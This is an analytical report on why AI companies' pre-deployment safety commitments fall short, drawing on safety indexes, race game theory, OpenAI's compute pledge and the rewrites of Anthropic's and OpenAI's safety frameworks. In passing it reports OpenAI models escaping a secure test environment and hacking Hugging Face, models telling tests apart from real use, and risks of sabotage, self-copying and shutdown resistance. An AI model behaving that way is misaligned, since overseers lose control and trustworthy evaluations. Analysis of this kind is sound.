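The leading companies' grades are low mainly because nearly all of them omit the same things. No company had run trials with human users on the flagship model that the index examined, although Anthropic had run them on an earlier model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Almost none had obtained a truly independent review of its evaluations. Outside testers examined some models, but they were often paid by the developer or bound by publication terms that the developer didn't fully disclose. One reviewer also thought the companies defined dangerous capabilities too narrowly and didn't explain how they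 chose which risks to test.

A C+ is a panel's opinion of the evidence, so it doesn't measure what share of the required testing a company did. Some of the seven reviewers didn't grade every area, and the institute averaged their grades and kept the individual ones confidential. Each reviewer weighted the indicators independently, so two could have agreed on every fact about a company and still given it different grades. With so few reviewers, small differences between companies' grades mean little, but the gap between a C+ and an F would probably remain with a different panel.

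The institute itself campaigns for much stricter control of advanced AI. In its release for the index, which Axios quoted, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said that companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The index counts whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Both indicators fall under information sharing, so they can affect the overall grade but not, at least directly, the grade for risk assessment.

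Several reviewers also have strong public positions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Sneha Revanur runs a group that campaigns for AI regulation, and David Krueger called the lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous". The institute says it chose reviewers with relevant expertise and no conflicts of interest. A panel more sympathetic to the companies might have given higher grades throughout, but four companies would still have had almost no evidence to show. The ranking of the companies is therefore more reliable than the grades themselves.

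Companies could add to the record by answering the institute's survey. xAI, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer it, and all four scored D- or lower for risk assessment. Their scores may be low partly because they didn't reply, since a reply could have described tests that the reviewers never saw. But Z.ai did reply and still got an F.

### What public documents cannot settle

These exercises largely agree on which companies do best. Anthropic came first in three of them and second to OpenAI in the White House study. This agreement is limited evidence that the rankings are right, because the scorers often read the same documents. The Future of Life Institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and used SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers chose the grades. Anthropic could do well in every exercise by writing more than its competitors about the same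 amount of testing.

The scorers also cannot check whether a published account is true. The index assumes that official reports are truthful, and calls this a significant limitation given the stakes. In the White House study, a company could earn a point by stating that it had red-teamed a model, even without any records of the tests. Scores can therefore be too low when companies don't disclose their work, and too high when they exaggerate it.

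The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the science written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, describes a similar lack of evidence. Its key findings, reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw (2026), include that companies' safety commitments have expanded and that most efforts to manage risk remain voluntary. An earlier update to the report, summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), says that implementation of the frameworks "can be mixed".

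The report also gives reasons for the missing evidence. Developers often keep control of key information, according to CADE Project's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* adds that economic incentives discourage transparency. Fuller disclosure would help, but even an honest and complete record of a company's tests could miss a dangerous capability because, according to the findings on barnoldlaw, models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use.

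Missing evidence may bias the scores as well as make them noisier, because a company has more reason to publish a thorough assessment than a thin one. Silence is therefore probably some evidence of weak testing, and it is stronger evidence when disclosure would be harmless. A company can disclose how many days outside testers had with a model, or whether they tested the released version, without helping an attacker, so silence on those points is fairly suspicious. Silence about the details of a biological-weapons test or the protection of model weights is almost no evidence of weak testing, because disclosing them could help an attacker.

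## Why a costly assessment can lose to an early release

People at AI companies may have been sincere when they endorsed pre-deployment risk assessment, even if their companies' public records on it are poor. Someone can want every powerful model assessed, work for a company that has promised to do it, and still have strong business reasons to cut the assessment short when a launch is near.

### One company's decision

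Suppose a company has just trained a model, M. It can assess M thoroughly, or it can run a few quick checks and release M now. If the company cared only about money, it would choose the thorough assessment when

> harm it would itself bear + expected penalties > direct cost + loss from delay

"Harm" here means the average harm that the assessment would prevent by leading the company to find and fix dangers. The expected penalty is the penalty for skipping the assessment multiplied by the chance of incurring it.

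In a hypothetical case, an assessment costs $5 million, the delay costs another $50 million, and together they lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. On average the assessment prevents $100 million of harm, so it is well worth doing for society as a whole. But if the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, the assessment saves it an average of $10 million and costs it $55 million. Expected penalties for skipping the assessment would have to exceed $45 million to change the company's decision. With a one in ten chance of getting caught, that would take a fine of more than $450 million.

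The company's share of the harm could easily be that small. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, expect AI companies to underinvest in preventing harm to people who are not their customers. They compare this harm to that from a faulty car brake, which can injure pedestrians as well as the driver who chose the car. They also note that companies may give too little weight to the worst disasters, because no company can pay out more than it has. If a $100 billion accident would bankrupt the company, a $10 trillion accident would cost it no more.

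Delay also affects society differently from the company. If customers buy a competitor's model while M is in testing, the company loses those sales, but society loses little. However, people who would have benefited from M have to wait for it, and the company counts only the part of their benefit that they would have paid for. The company could therefore be too cautious with a model that has modest risks and large benefits. For severe risks, the harm to outsiders probably outweighs these effects, so the company will sometimes skip an assessment that would be worthwhile for society.

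The company also has to guess how dangerous M is before assessing it. If its staff are overconfident, they will estimate that the preventable harm is close to zero, and a thorough assessment will look like a waste of several weeks.

It is harder to say how much a delay hurts a company. According to Askell and colleagues, a company that releases first may win customers who later find it inconvenient to switch, and may get scarce chips, data and researchers before its competitors do. But a company that releases second can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and some studies of other industries find that late entrants often do better. Askell and colleagues therefore present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic cases, in which being first is at least moderately valuable. Still, executives act on what they believe, and Amodei's view that six weeks is a substantial delay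 suggests that at least one of them thinks speed matters a lot.

In 2026, after two of its models escaped a secure testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI described what stronger security had required. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that securing the training and evaluation of its models took "substantial engineering work", caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and added safeguards that "require meaningful compute". These are OpenAI's own descriptions, and they concern security during development, which probably takes much more work and computing power than assessing one finished model. But they show that safety work can compete with research for the same engineers and chips, so a company that does it gives up whatever they would otherwise have produced.

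### Two companies that would both rather wait

The loss from delay depends on what competitors do. Suppose companies A and B are each about to release a model, and each can either wait for a proper assessment or rush. The payoffs below are invented, with A's listed first, and include the harm each company expects to bear.

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 10, 10 | 3, 12 |
| **A rushes** | 12, 3 | 6, 6 |

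If B waits, A gets 12 by rushing and 10 by waiting. If B rushes, A gets 6 by rushing and 3 by waiting. A does better by rushing either way, and so does B. They both rush and get 6 each, although they could have gotten 10 each if both had waited.

Both chief executives would prefer that everyone wait. They could have sincerely answered "strongly agree" in the 2023 expert survey, because the question was about what labs in general should do. At launch, each decides what their own company should do while the other remains free to rush.

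A penalty for rushing, F, could be a fine, a lost contract or damage to the company's reputation. If F is below 2, rushing remains the better choice whatever the other company does, so the penalty affects the companies' profits but not their choices. If F is above 3, waiting is always better.

When the penalty F is between 2 and 3, each company wants to wait if the other waits and to rush if the other rushes, so the result depends on trust. If A thinks B will wait with probability p, A's average payoff is 3 + 7p from waiting and 6 + 6p − F from rushing. Waiting is better when p is greater than 3 − F. A therefore has to be more than 90% confident that B will wait if the penalty is 2.1, but only more than 10% confident if it is 2.9. A slightly larger penalty can greatly reduce the trust needed, and a penalty that looks too small might succeed if the companies had better reasons to believe each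 other.

Askell and colleagues use the same kind of game to identify what makes cooperation more likely. Besides trust, the factors are how much companies gain if they all cooperate, how much one loses by cooperating alone, how much one gains by exploiting a cautious competitor, and how much they all lose if everyone is reckless. In this example, customers who pay more for a well-tested model would raise the payoffs for assessing (10 and 3), while fines would lower the payoffs for releasing early (12 and 6).

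Fear of a race is not enough to get both companies to wait. Suppose both chief executives become convinced that an all-out race would be terrible, so the payoff when both rush falls from 6 to 2 while the other payoffs stay the same. A now does better to wait if B rushes (3 instead of 2), but still does better to rush if B waits (12 instead of 10). Askell and colleagues point out that more trust makes things worse in games of this type, because a company that trusts its competitor to be careful can profit from being careless.

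Companies release models repeatedly, which gives them more reason to wait. Suppose each company waits until the other rushes, then rushes at every later launch. A company that rushes first gains 2 at that launch and loses 4 at every later one. It does better to keep waiting if it values each launch more than a third as much as the one before it. That condition seems easy to meet for companies that expect to be in business for years. It would be harder to meet if a company thought the next model might put it permanently ahead.

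But that threat works only if B notices when A rushes. The groups that scored companies' public documents often couldn't tell whether a company had tested a model properly, and a competitor may not know much more. Companies can also do something between waiting and rushing, such as shortening the tests. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such cases, and also companies that fall short unintentionally. A company could believe it was cooperating while its competitor saw a quick launch and concluded that it wasn't.

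A company in this position has a good reason to ask for a penalty that would apply to itself. If the penalty, F, is above 3, neither company rushes, so neither pays it, and each gets 10 instead of 6. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend its AI law so that companies would have to monitor models for serious incidents during development and meet stronger cybersecurity requirements. OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier.

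A less flattering explanation comes from Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies because smaller ones would find the costs harder to absorb. OpenAI had made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state-level requirements. Either explanation would account for the request, so the request does little to show which is right, and Kimura thinks both could be.

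### Races with more competitors

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of capability minus safety wins the race. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

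If a team succeeds, it gets 1 and every other team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If there is a disaster, every team gets 0. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 considers a competitor's success as bad as a disaster.

The researchers then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to an equally safe competitor is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε, so it loses ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

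> s = μ / (en)

If the formula gives a value above 1, every team chooses complete safety. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity between them grows. It rises with μ, because when μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team can't gain much by cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues also analyzed the cases where each team knows only its own capability and where every team knows all the teams' capabilities. The table uses their formulas with μ set to 1, which means that giving up all safety gains a team just enough to offset the largest possible gap in capability.

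| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These percentages depend on μ and are not forecasts. If μ were 2 instead of 1, the 50% risk for two hostile teams who know nothing would fall to zero. The direction of the effects is more informative than their size, but it can also reverse. Extra teams lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and μ is high.

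The winning team loses everything it hoped to gain if there is a disaster, yet it still gives up safety. Exposing companies to ruin may therefore not be enough to make them careful if they think losing to a competitor would be nearly as bad. This claim is stronger than the cost inequality, in which companies neglect safety because the harm falls on other people.

Surprisingly, information about capability can make teams less safe in Armstrong and colleagues' model. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team, divided by enmity. With full enmity and a lead of 0.2, it chooses a safety level of only 0.2. This need not contradict Askell and colleagues' argument that openness helps companies trust each other, because they mean openness about a company's intentions and actions, not its capability. On these two accounts, AI companies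 publish close to the worst combination of information, with plenty of benchmark scores that show how close the race is and much less that would show whether a competitor's assessment was thorough.

The biggest weakness of the race model is its assumption that one company wins once and for all. Askell and colleagues think AI development may instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. A company that loses one launch could then win the next, so a loss does less harm and the pressure to cut safety is probably weaker. The race model also leaves out customers, courts and regulators, who could punish a reckless winner.

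### Whether customers, courts and reputation already reward care

Most industries reward speed without driving companies to keep lowering their safety standards. Pharmaceutical companies, for instance, would make more money by selling a new drug sooner, but customers avoid products they think are dangerous, injured people sue, and a company with a bad reputation loses business for years. If these pressures work for drugs, they might work for AI.

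Askell and colleagues raise this objection themselves and reply that older industries have stronger regulation and liability, which make companies pay for more of the harm they cause. Rules that punish carelessness give drug companies much of their incentive to be careful, so these companies are weak evidence that an industry without such rules would behave as well.

The objection is still partly right, especially when the customer suffers the harm. If a bank's chatbot reveals account details, the bank will notice, complain and perhaps switch to another company's model, so the AI company has a direct financial reason to test for that failure. That reason is weaker when someone uses M to help make a biological weapon. The victims probably never chose M and could not have examined it. They may be unable to prove that M made the difference, and the damage may far exceed what the company could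 pay.

Commercial incentives should therefore produce decent testing for everyday failures and much less for rare catastrophes. Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments is consistent with this. It found that more companies documented some red teaming than documented red teaming for every risk named in the commitments, although differences in disclosure could also explain that.

Concern for its reputation can also restrain a company when the victim isn't a customer, provided that the harm is visible and people can trace it to the company. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI accepted expensive new controls and paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security, which suggests that commercial pressure doesn't always win. But OpenAI changed course only after the attack, and everyone could learn from it because it was small. A company that never recovers from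 a catastrophe can't learn from it in the same way.

People at AI companies also care about more than money. Askell and colleagues call the purely profit-seeking company a worst case that they don't find plausible, and they worry that describing companies this way could make it true. Concern for the public adds to the left side of the inequality, but in the earlier example it would have to be worth at least $45 million to the company. The people who feel it most also may not be the people who choose the launch date.

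### A pledge of computing power

Timing also weakens reputation as an incentive to keep promises. A company gets praise, recruits and perhaps lighter regulation when it announces a promise, but has to keep it only later. By then it already has most of the benefit, and breaking its word would lose it only the remaining goodwill. If outsiders have only an even chance of noticing, a loss of goodwill worth 4 in the two-company example becomes an expected penalty of 2.

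OpenAI's pledge of computing power to safety research is a good example, although it concerned research on future systems, not pre-launch assessments. In July 2023 the company announced Superalignment, a team that would look for ways to control AI systems far smarter than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the team.

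Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to six people familiar with the team's work, who all said it never received anything close to the promised 20%. OpenAI budgeted its chips quarterly, and researchers could ask for more between budget meetings. According to these sources, the company's leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. The pledge was for four years, but the team had to compete for chips every quarter with projects that had more immediate uses.

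One source told Kahn that nobody ever explained to the team how to calculate the 20%. The wording could have meant 20% in each year, 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of the computing power in the fourth year. Under the last reading, OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team ten months into the four years. To keep the promise, it would have had to give the remaining computing power to other people doing the same kind of research.

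According to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the team got around 1% to 2%, on OpenAI's oldest hardware. On the more lenient reading, OpenAI would have spread the 20% evenly over four years, and the team would have received a little over 4% by the time it closed. If the reported figure is a share of the same total, the team got less than half of that.

The pledge should also have become easier to keep. It covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so any chips the company obtained later would have made the promised amount a smaller part of its total.

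OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, thanked him and said that the company needed to keep improving its safety work to match each new model. They proposed focusing on rigorous testing of models under development instead of theoretical work on how to make later ones safe. As Kahn reports their reply, they didn't dispute the shortage or say how much computing power the team had received.

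The sources were anonymous, partly because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company, and people whose project has just closed may judge their employer harshly. They also disagreed about the history. Five said the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and then lost his influence after Altman returned. Another said the team had struggled from the start. Still, six people agreed on the main point, and the company had good reason to publish any figure that would refute them. OpenAI probably fell well short of what most readers would have understood the pledge to mean, even if the wording makes a strict breach hard to prove.

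### When policy and practice come apart

Promises can also fail without a race, through decoupling. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations adopt many formal policies because outsiders expect them to, and often ignore the ones that get in the way of the work. An AI company that publishes a safety framework but skips the tests would be an example. Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later extended the idea to organisations that faithfully carry out a policy even though it does little for its stated purpose. This would include an AI company that runs every test but would launch whatever the results.

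A company can fail to follow its own risk assessment framework even when everyone involved acts in good faith. The safety team can write the framework intending it to be used, while the product team sets a launch date that leaves no time to follow it.

The chemical industry offers one of the best tests of whether a voluntary code changes what companies do. In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, created the Responsible Care programme. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with an unfavourable opinion of the industry rose from 40% to 58% over the decade. According to Nash, such codes emerge in industries that the public considers unsafe or unable to control themselves.

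Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which contained more than 100 management practices. Companies had to have a programme for reducing waste, for example, but set their own targets. They graded their own progress once a year, and the chief executive signed the result, but no outsider had to check it. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

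King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. American law requires plants above a certain size to report their toxic emissions, so the researchers had data on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry, and measured how far each plant was above or below that level.

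Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to be members of Responsible Care. Members then reduced their pollution, measured relative to the rest of the industry, more slowly than non-members did. That difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, a method that relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. They therefore advise caution about concluding that Responsible Care made its members worse, but they found no sign that it made them better.

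Total toxic emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the same years, so a chemical company could have cited its own falling emissions as proof that the code worked. Only a comparison with non-members would have shown otherwise. Likewise, when an AI company cites improved testing as evidence that its commitments matter, the testing might have improved anyway.

The study's statistical models explain little of the variation in how fast companies improved. Members may have reported emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. Responsible Care covered emergency planning, worker safety and transport as well as pollution, so members could also have improved in ways that emissions data don't capture.

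King and Lenox think that some companies joined Responsible Care for protection. Membership made careful and careless companies look alike, and after an accident a company could say that it had followed the industry's accepted practice. *Policing Pollution*, an Australian study (Cunningham 1994), had already identified collective action problems in the program. Each company benefits from the industry's better reputation whether or not it does the work, so each has a reason to leave the work to others.

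In Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme, which third parties would verify. King later wrote, in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping Responsible Care achieve its promise. A code without enforcement can therefore be a step towards a better one, though in this case the change took more than ten years and required unwelcome evidence.

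Self-regulation has worked in the nuclear industry. King and Lenox cite Joseph Rees's 1994 study of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators run to inspect each other's plants and share good practice. Rees concluded that the institute had been highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The nuclear industry had fewer companies than the chemical industry, and government regulation limited competition between them, so an operator had less to gain by skimping on safety. The institute also had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The institute twice passed its findings to the commission, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

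In terms of the two-company example, the nuclear industry had a lower reward for rushing alone and a penalty probably well above 3. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete fiercely, mostly choose their own thresholds and largely report on themselves, so Responsible Care in the 1990s is probably the closer comparison. King and Lenox's study would also be much harder to repeat for AI, because no law has produced ten years of comparable measurements on what AI companies test and what their models can do.

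## How commitments are worded and rewritten

AI companies write the rules they promise to follow, just as the chemical companies in Responsible Care set their own targets. If a rule becomes too expensive to follow, a company can break it and risk its reputation, or rewrite it and stay in compliance. How much a promise constrains a company therefore depends on its wording, including the terms for changing it.

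### What makes a promise bind

Outsiders and employees can hold a company to a promise more easily when the promise names a definite action. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from May 2025, covered the case where Anthropic had a model that needed stronger security than the company could yet provide. If a newer model in training turned out to be at least as capable, Anthropic wrote, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". (ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's name for a set of safeguards.) Employees could have checked whether training had stopped. In the July 2026 version, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases its other commitments don't cover, a promise it could keep by discussing a pause and deciding against it.

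Coggins, Daniell and colleagues (2025) examined which actions OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires, encourages, allows, discourages or prohibits. Their paper's title states their conclusion: *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. That conclusion may seem too strict, because the framework plainly instructs OpenAI to "halt further development" of a model that reaches the Critical threshold.

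The conditions for ending a commitment matter as much as the action it promises. OpenAI's halt lasts "until we have specified" safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Read literally, this means OpenAI could end the halt by writing them down, but the framework also requires such safeguards during development, so OpenAI would presumably have to install them too. OpenAI's leaders would decide whether the safeguards were sufficient, since they can "approve or reject" the advice of the company's Safety Advisory Group. These details became important in 2026, when OpenAI reported that its Astra model might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Outsiders have also disputed with OpenAI how the framework's wording applied to GPT-5.3-Codex.

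The company usually controls the text as well. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, propose changes to it. The board then approves them "in consultation with the LTBT", the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that oversees parts of Anthropic's safety work. The trust can object but apparently cannot veto a change, so the board could remove even the strictest promise in a single meeting.

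### OpenAI's clause on careless competitors

OpenAI labelled its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) "a living document", so it never promised to leave the framework unchanged. In version 2, published in April 2025, the company added that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first

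- confirm that the risks had actually changed;
- acknowledge the adjustment publicly;
- assess that the adjustment "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm";
- keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", which presumably means more protective than the competitor's.

OpenAI attributed the new version as a whole to the growing number of companies building frontier models, its own faster releases and what it had learned from a year of using the framework. Fortune (2025) reported that the line about competitors drew criticism.

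The third condition is the weakest. Once a careless competitor has released a dangerous model, any one company can relax its safeguards and add only a little to the total risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the competitor's model creates a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that OpenAI would add 0.1 percentage points by relaxing its own safeguards. OpenAI could reasonably call that a small increase, but five companies doing the same would raise the total risk to 1.5%. The fourth condition does not help much either, because a company can easily be more protective than a competitor with almost no safeguards.

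The requirement for public acknowledgement is more useful, because outsiders would at least know when to question OpenAI's use of the clause. OpenAI can't invoke it secretly without breaking its own rules, and it can't act on a rumour that a competitor is about to release something.

OpenAI also changed what the framework covers, which can weaken a policy without altering any promise in it. Version 2 took one part of the first version's "model autonomy" category, a model's ability to improve AI systems, and gave it its own thresholds. Another part, a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, became a "research category" with no thresholds, because OpenAI considered its understanding of the threat too immature. OpenAI suggested restoring thresholds for this category if a model showed the ability.

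### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's rewrite went further. Version 3.0 of its policy took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced version 2.2.

| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Central promise | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless safeguards keep the risks acceptable | Anthropic recommends strong safeguards to the whole industry, but "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
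| When Anthropic will stop | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | If it leads, it will delay as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead"; it will also delay to match competitors who all have strong safeguards |
| If competitors are careless | "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" | No promise to delay |
| Notice of a change | It will publish the new text "before any changes take effect" | It will publish the new text "prior to or on its effective date" |

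As the third row shows, the old pledge already had an exception. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, writing for GovAI, trace it to 2023, when Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor racing recklessly towards a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic broadened the exception so that it applied if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. That was looser than the clause OpenAI later adopted, which applies only if a competitor has released its system.

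Anthropic put this exception in a footnote to its rules on changing the policy. If it used the exception, it would admit how high the overall risk was and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The pledge was therefore conditional from the start, and Anthropic made it more conditional sixteen months before dropping it.

Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards, which it could lower if competitors were careless. Under version 3.0, it starts from weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

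The new promises to delay don't cover what may be the most likely situation, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. They also apply only to models that Anthropic calls "highly capable", which in version 3.0 meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one. A model that could help experts design a new pathogen, but could not speed up AI research that much, would not trigger them. For such a model, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its existing ones and says it will share with policymakers what it learns about the most worrying threats.

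### Anthropic's reasons and what it added

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for version 3.0. The first was that its thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

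Anthropic also said that the political climate had turned against regulation and that some safeguards were impossible for any company to achieve alone. The research organisation RAND, for example, describes its highest level of protection against theft of model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic considered defining its future safeguards so that it could easily comply, but decided this would defeat the policy's purpose.

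Anthropic promised two new kinds of document to make up for some of what it removed. Every three to six months it will publish a Risk Report, which must explain whether and why the benefits of its models justify their risks. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would create the danger anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Anthropic will also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments".

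In the same announcement, Anthropic said the old policy had led it to develop better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests, because it had to treat the filters as a requirement for launching models. It isn't clear that optional goals will have the same effect. The early evidence is mildly encouraging. Anthropic's (2026) history of the policy records that by 2 April 2026 the company had met two Roadmap goals, launching some ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how keeping more data could improve its safeguards. These were among the easier goals, though, since launching a project takes much less effort than making it work.

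### Nine versions in under three years

| Version | Effective date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | First policy, with a promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Full tests every six months instead of three; broader exception for careless competitors; new threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | More thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
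| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | No more pledge to pause; Risk Reports and Roadmaps added |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | New threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons |
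| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | AI research threshold revised again; only 200 or more employees, instead of all regular-clearance staff, must receive the full Risk Report |

Some of these changes fixed mistakes. When Anthropic reviewed its first year, it found that it had finished one round of tests three days late and concluded that a three-month interval led to rushed work. It had also promised to show a specific safety margin between its models' abilities and its thresholds, but its methods could not measure that margin reliably. Version 2.0 relaxed both rules. An independent tester might well have recommended the same changes, although it looks bad that Anthropic had already broken both rules.

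Companies changed other rules just as following them was about to become burdensome. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by its ASL-3 security standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 safeguards into use. It argued that the weapons threat depends on many people getting unguarded access to a model, which is more likely to happen if someone finds a way around the filters than if one of a few employees steals the model. This is plausible, but Anthropic could have made the same argument when it defined the standard's scope in 2024.

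Under version 2.2, if a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to write an "affirmative case" arguing that it had reduced the risk from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 did not meet this threshold, but said that confidently ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed the threshold and kept only a much higher one.

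Anthropic had already published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and its Risk Reports continue that analysis. Anthropic therefore still has to do most of the writing, but it no longer has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable before going ahead.

Version 3.4 shows how hard these thresholds are to define. If AI tools made research dramatically faster but other obstacles slowed it down by as much, overall progress would stay constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross its threshold, because the threshold is meant to catch the start of rapid self-improvement. That definition is reasonable, but it means that a large contribution from AI would not be enough by itself to cross it.

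Version 3.4 appears to be Anthropic's latest as of early October 2026. OpenAI has been rewriting its safety rules since the Hugging Face breach, so its April 2025 wording may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

In the summer 2026 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally", some of them citing conditions about competitors. The institute notes in its summary that they did so "despite calling publicly for a pause". Reviewers called the changes "moving goalposts" and argued that these changes had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

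The changes behind this finding differ in size. Anthropic removed its central pledge, while OpenAI kept its instruction to halt at the Critical threshold but added an exception that applies if competitors are careless. The Future of Life Institute urges Google DeepMind to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments" and says it is unclear which of the company's bodies could stop a deployment without its executives. The institute's main recommendations for Meta concern measurable thresholds, audits and whistleblower protection, not pauses.

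Google DeepMind also expanded its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal deployment, and Meta added detail on how it identifies threats. In December 2025 METR still counted both among the nine companies whose frameworks set conditions for halting a deployment. Unless they have since removed those conditions, their changes are probably better described as weakening their commitments than as voiding them.

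### Whether Anthropic should have kept its pledge

A promise to pause matters most when a company has the most to lose by pausing. Critics argue that if the company can withdraw the promise as that moment approaches, it was never a commitment, and the company gave nothing in return for years of goodwill. Writing for GovAI, Williams and Freund accept part of this criticism. They say Anthropic gave the impression of a binding pledge and failed to correct people who believed it. They also think an actual pause would have been a credible warning to governments. A Risk Report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but explained why it was releasing the model anyway would attract much less attention.

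Anthropic replied that a careful company can't make the world safe by pausing on its own. It wrote that if one company paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research. It acknowledged that this situation had "not yet arisen", but considered it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument supports a conditional pledge. But Anthropic already had one, so careless competitors alone don't explain why it needed to drop the pledge altogether. Williams and Freund give a better reason, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because it might then have had to accept very expensive safeguards or a pause. If it had used its exception instead, it would have had an incentive to claim that its own contribution to the risk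 was small.

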